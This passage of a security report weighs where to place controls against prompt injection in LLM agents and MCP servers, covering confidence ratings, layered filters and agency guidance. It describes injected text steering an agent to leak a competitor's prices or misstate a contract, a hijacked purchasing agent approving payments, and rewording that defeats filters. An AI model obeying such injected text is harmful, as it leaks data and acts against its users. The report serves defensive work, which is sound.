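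According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support for these labels, but only for some tools. GitHub's MCP server can label the results it returns. It marks everything from a private project as trusted, which is risky if someone has copied a stranger's text into the project. Microsoft plans to propose a standard way to send labels through MCP, which would help tools from different makers preserve them.

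Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. This model sees only a description of the action, not the web page's unfiltered text. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes it as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. But the model that plans the actions still reads the web pages, so injected text can influence the plan. Chrome then relies on the second model's judgement or its other safeguards to stop a bad action.

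## How should a team decide which control goes where?

No team can install every control described so far, and CaMeL's results show that strong protection can make an assistant much less useful. To choose, a team needs to know how reliable each control is and where it must be placed to check the actions that matter. Krakauer and Schaad propose four questions for making this choice, which are good for judging a control's reliability but less helpful for deciding where to put it.

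### Four questions about a control

Krakauer and Schaad have the developer of an MCP server take one control and ask:

1. Can a unit test prove that it works? If not, go to question 3.
2. Can an attacker get around it without exploiting a bug? If not, confidence is high.
3. Does it work predictably on threats that pass through the server, but fail against threats that arise outside it? If so, confidence is medium.
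4. Can an attacker defeat it with new wording, with encoding or by relying on the model's unpredictability? Any control that gets this far should fail here, so confidence is low.

For example, a checksum (a short value computed from a file) shows whether a downloaded software library matches the published version. A unit test can prove that the comparison works, but the checksum will still match if someone tampered with the library before its release. That threat arises outside the server, so confidence in the check is medium.

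A server can also strip known attack phrases from the text its tools return, and a programmer can test this on those phrases. The attack passes through the server, so the answer to question 3 is no. On question 4, an attacker can defeat the control with new wording, without exploiting a bug. Confidence is low.

### Ten risks and a failed experiment

Krakauer and Schaad applied the questions to a list of ten MCP risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance:

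| Main place for a control | Risks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed tokens and secrets, growing privileges, weak authentication | High |
| Server | Tampered software dependencies, command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing audit records, unapproved ("shadow") MCP servers | Medium |
| Protocol | Poisoned tool descriptions, subverted intent, injected or over-shared context | Low |

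"Protocol" means that only a change to MCP itself can remove the root cause. The four questions alone don't determine where a control goes, because medium confidence appears in the table at both the server and the gateway. Krakauer and Schaad choose between those two by separately judging whether a single server can observe the threat.

They checked the results on a commercial file-transfer server. Its token check rejected expired tokens, as predicted. The developers tried to separate data from instructions by wrapping outside content in markers with unique identifiers, but this failed because nothing in MCP carries or recognises such a boundary. A plan to mask sensitive fields didn't reach the finished product because it would have made the server less useful. The company left gateway controls to its customers.

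The failed markers show what a server can't do alone. In FIDES and CaMeL, the software around the model keeps similar labels outside the prompt and checks them before each tool call. The team behind the company assistant writes its own harness, so it can do this too. It can therefore still control a risk in the "protocol" row, though doing so is harder.

### Would another analyst agree?

Krakauer and Schaad write that the questions give the same result whoever applies them, but they report no test in which several people applied them independently. Their evidence is one case study, in which the observer took part in the work. They acknowledge this as a source of bias, and say they fixed the questions before applying them to the case.

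A simple test would be to have several developers rate the ten risks separately and compare their answers. They would probably disagree on question 2. A compromised library that passes the checksum counts as a way around that control. A stolen token that hasn't expired also passes the token check, even when the check has no bug, yet Krakauer and Schaad give token exposure high confidence. An analyst who treated the two cases alike would lower that rating to medium. The answer depends on whether the control is meant to reject expired tokens or to keep out unauthorized users.

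Some disagreements wouldn't change the result. Krakauer and Schaad write that stripping attack phrases "just passes" question 1. Someone who judged that it fails would go straight to question 3 and still end at low confidence.

Rating controls instead of risks also helps. Krakauer and Schaad tried a risk that wasn't on the list, an attacker filling the model's context window. Among the controls for it, a limit on requests to one server got high confidence, monitoring across servers got medium, and a budget for each server's share of the context got low.

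### Three rules for the company assistant

The same questions work outside MCP servers if "server" becomes whichever component holds the control:

| Rule | Can a unit test prove it? | Way around without a bug? | Fails only against outside threats? | Does rewording defeat it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document search returns only files the employee may open | Yes | No, if permissions are current | Not asked | Not asked | High |
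| The mail tool refuses addresses outside the company | Yes | Yes, a script can send data without the mail tool | Yes | Not asked | Medium |
| A classifier drops passages that look like instructions | No | Not asked | No | Yes | Low |

The document search's rating depends on how the team builds it. If the index holds out-of-date permissions, confidence falls to medium, because the permissions changed in another system and a filter with no bugs will still apply the old ones.

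The team can close some of the ways around the mail rule, for example by blocking direct network access from scripts and checking who belongs to each mailing list.

The team has to check separately whether a rule prevents the harm, because a high confidence rating doesn't show that it does. A rule that let the mail tool send mail to any registered supplier would get the same rating as the stricter one.

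### From a rule to a place

To choose a place, a team can ask which facts the decision needs and which actions have to pass the control.

Suppose no supplier may receive another supplier's prices. Enforcing this rule requires knowing where a text came from and who will receive it. The document search has only the origin, and a tool gateway has only the recipient. The harness has both, so the rule belongs there, unless the harness attaches the origin to each call for the gateway to check.

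Enforcing a rule that no program may send data to an unlisted destination requires checking only the destination. Scripts can make connections without going through the harness, so a network block enforces this rule better than the harness does. A rule about which models the company's applications may use has to cover every application, so the gateway is a natural place to enforce it.

The team should then confirm that the actions pass through the chosen point. The guardscope tests did this by comparing each control's log with the operating system's record.

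### When a second layer helps

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If their errors are independent, the result is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10% still get through. For filters with equal miss rates *p*, the general formula is

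P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.2, 2.8% of attacks get past both filters, and at 0.5, 5.5% do. A modest overlap therefore removes much of the benefit.

A team can measure how often two filters miss the same attacks by running the second filter only on attacks that get past the first. If 100 out of 1,000 test attacks pass the first filter and 60 of those also pass the second, the second filter stops only 40% of what reaches it, even though it stops 90% when tested alone. An attacker who can test against both filters will look for attacks that pass both, so a test on a fixed set of attacks will overstate the protection.

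Filters built on similar models may well miss the same problems. The security vendor Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that a checker from the same model family as the model that wrote the output shares its blind spots. That is plausible, but Mend.io offers no measurements to support it, and the company sells independent checking.

Controls are more likely to add protection when they examine different things. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks try to send data to a stranger and 20 try to send it to a registered supplier. A classifier that misses 10% of each kind lets through eight of the first and two of the second. A rule that allows data to go only to colleagues and registered suppliers then stops the eight, so two attacks succeed. But if the attackers learn the rule and aim all 100 attacks at a registered supplier, ten get past the classifier and the rule stops none of them. Combining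 weak defences can still help. When Deep and colleagues combined several, no secret came out verbatim.

Two copies of the same rule can also be useful, because the second still works when a bug or an attacker disables the first. For example, both the harness and the mail server can check recipients, although an address that the rule wrongly permits will pass both checks.

Every layer adds wrongful refusals too. If two filters each block 1% of ordinary requests independently, together they block 1.99%.

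### Who can change a control, and what it costs

A company can fix a control quickly only if it owns it:

| Place | Who can change it | Delay | False denials | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model provider | Little, since training happens beforehand | Refusals of harmless tasks | New tests whenever the model changes |
| Application code | The application's developer | Negligible for most fixed rules, but possibly hours for human approval | Many if rules are too narrow | New rules for new tools and tasks |
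| Retrieval | The data owner sets permissions and the developer applies them | About 19 milliseconds in one test | Few if permissions are right | Current permissions and group lists |
| Gateway | The platform team | About 4 milliseconds for PayPal's basic checks, more with content filters | Set by the classifier's threshold, across all applications | Patches, credentials and tuning |

After a leak, the assistant's developer could narrow the mail rule the same day, but might wait months for a model with better training. The developer also needs the department that owns a contract to decide who should read it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the work similarly. Model developers still have work to do on prompt injection, while companies that deploy agents can use established controls such as sandboxes and least privilege.

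Learned filters are often the slowest automatic control. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, they usually involve a separate generative model, so a second model has to read the text. False denials can do more harm than the delay. For example, a strict information-flow policy more than halved the share of tasks an agent completed.

Teams can easily underestimate upkeep because a control that nobody maintains can keep running without any sign of trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an imaginary purchasing agent much like the company assistant. The organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool, inherits all that access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because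 every action carries the agent's own identity. The guidance also warns that checking permissions only when the system starts lets an attacker use an approval that is no longer valid.

Detection rules need upkeep and time to tune. Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, recommend waiting for at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning them, Help Net Security reports. They also recommend starting with the riskiest agents, so those agents run without tuned detection during that time.

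Reviewing an agent's actions takes people's attention. To reduce the number of approval requests, AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* suggests recording what the agent recommended and what the person decided, then relaxing approval for one type of action at a time. The company could, for example, stop reviewing summaries sent to managers but keep reviewing mail to suppliers. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but the record is weaker evidence about attacks, because six months of good recommendations may only mean that nobody attacked the assistant in that time.

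### Is the model ever a control?

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS write that "the model is never the control" in the guide that Help Net Security describes. They consider the most critical pattern for securing agents to be default-deny on tool calls, in which code blocks any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Agentic security*, which introduces the guide, adds that one-time security assessments are no longer enough for systems whose responses vary.

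Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want model training to be one part of a layered defence. They also prefer deterministic controls wherever a team can state the security property outside the model. But a deterministic control such as a fixed format for tool calls doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from changing the agent's goal. They would therefore add training, prompts and filters to reduce the remaining risk, and treat these as statistical controls that need continual testing. Kurakin and colleagues, who measured how well models resist injection on their own, also call for defences beyond the model.

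The argument for training is that fixed rules can't judge intent. A well-trained model, for example, might detect that the idea of sending the competitor's quote came from the supplier's own email.

The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send high-impact actions to a person regardless of confidence score, but they would let low-impact actions with a high score run unattended, so they still rely on a score in some cases. AWS sells prompt-injection classifiers to complement its fixed controls, and it expects that specialised agents might one day replace some fixed limits on other agents.

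The slogan is right about actions whose worst outcome the company can't accept. If sending every contract to a stranger would be ruinous, a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 is not enough. But the slogan is too strong for harms that no practical rule describes. Suppose injected text makes the assistant tell the manager that the contract allows no penalty. AWS offers a way to check a model's statements against a formal description of a subject, which could catch this error if someone had formalised the penalty clause. Few companies will formalise every contract, so the remaining defences are the model's own resistance to injected text, a second model and a careful reader.

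### What current guidance recommends

OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications advises teams to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what it can then do. Filtering and other preventive measures remain, but at a lower priority, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security-testing firm. Prompt injection is still first, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. A tool that only summarises mail shouldn't be able to send it. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools that run arbitrary code, such as the assistant's Python tool.

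In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance towards enforcement while agents run.

Incident data counted for a quarter of OWASP's ranking for the first time, and practitioners' votes made up the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to the effort teams put into preventing it. OWASP may be right, but the low count is poor evidence that the defences work, because public databases miss attacks that nobody notices and successful injections often leave no sign in the reply. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, with few votes but many incidents, according to Mend.io.

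David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also prioritizes deterministic limits on actions over keeping malicious text away from the model. The article recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The company assistant could not then open the contract while reading the supplier's email. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop the comparison the employee asked for, unless the team splits the work between separate models. David C also recommends monitoring failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts. Each action a fixed rule blocks can therefore serve as a warning.

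The NCSC also co-wrote the stricter Australian guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. That guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads supplier contracts and sends mail probably doesn't qualify. David C asks instead whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice to use sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

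In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked industry how to constrain and monitor the environments in which agents run, among other things. AWS wrote its four principles in reply. It argues that NIST's existing security frameworks still apply and need extending for agents. NIST only asked questions, so its request doesn't settle whether fixed rules or model training should come first.

RAND, a research organisation, lists controls for deployed AI systems but doesn't rank them or the places to put them. The list includes gateways, filters, limits on privileges, deterministic code that checks output, and tamper-evident logs, and it matches each control to threats from an older OWASP list. A team that looked up only prompt injection in RAND's tables would find input filters, monitoring and instructions to the model, but would miss the limits on privileges and network access, which RAND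 matches to a different threat, excessive agency.
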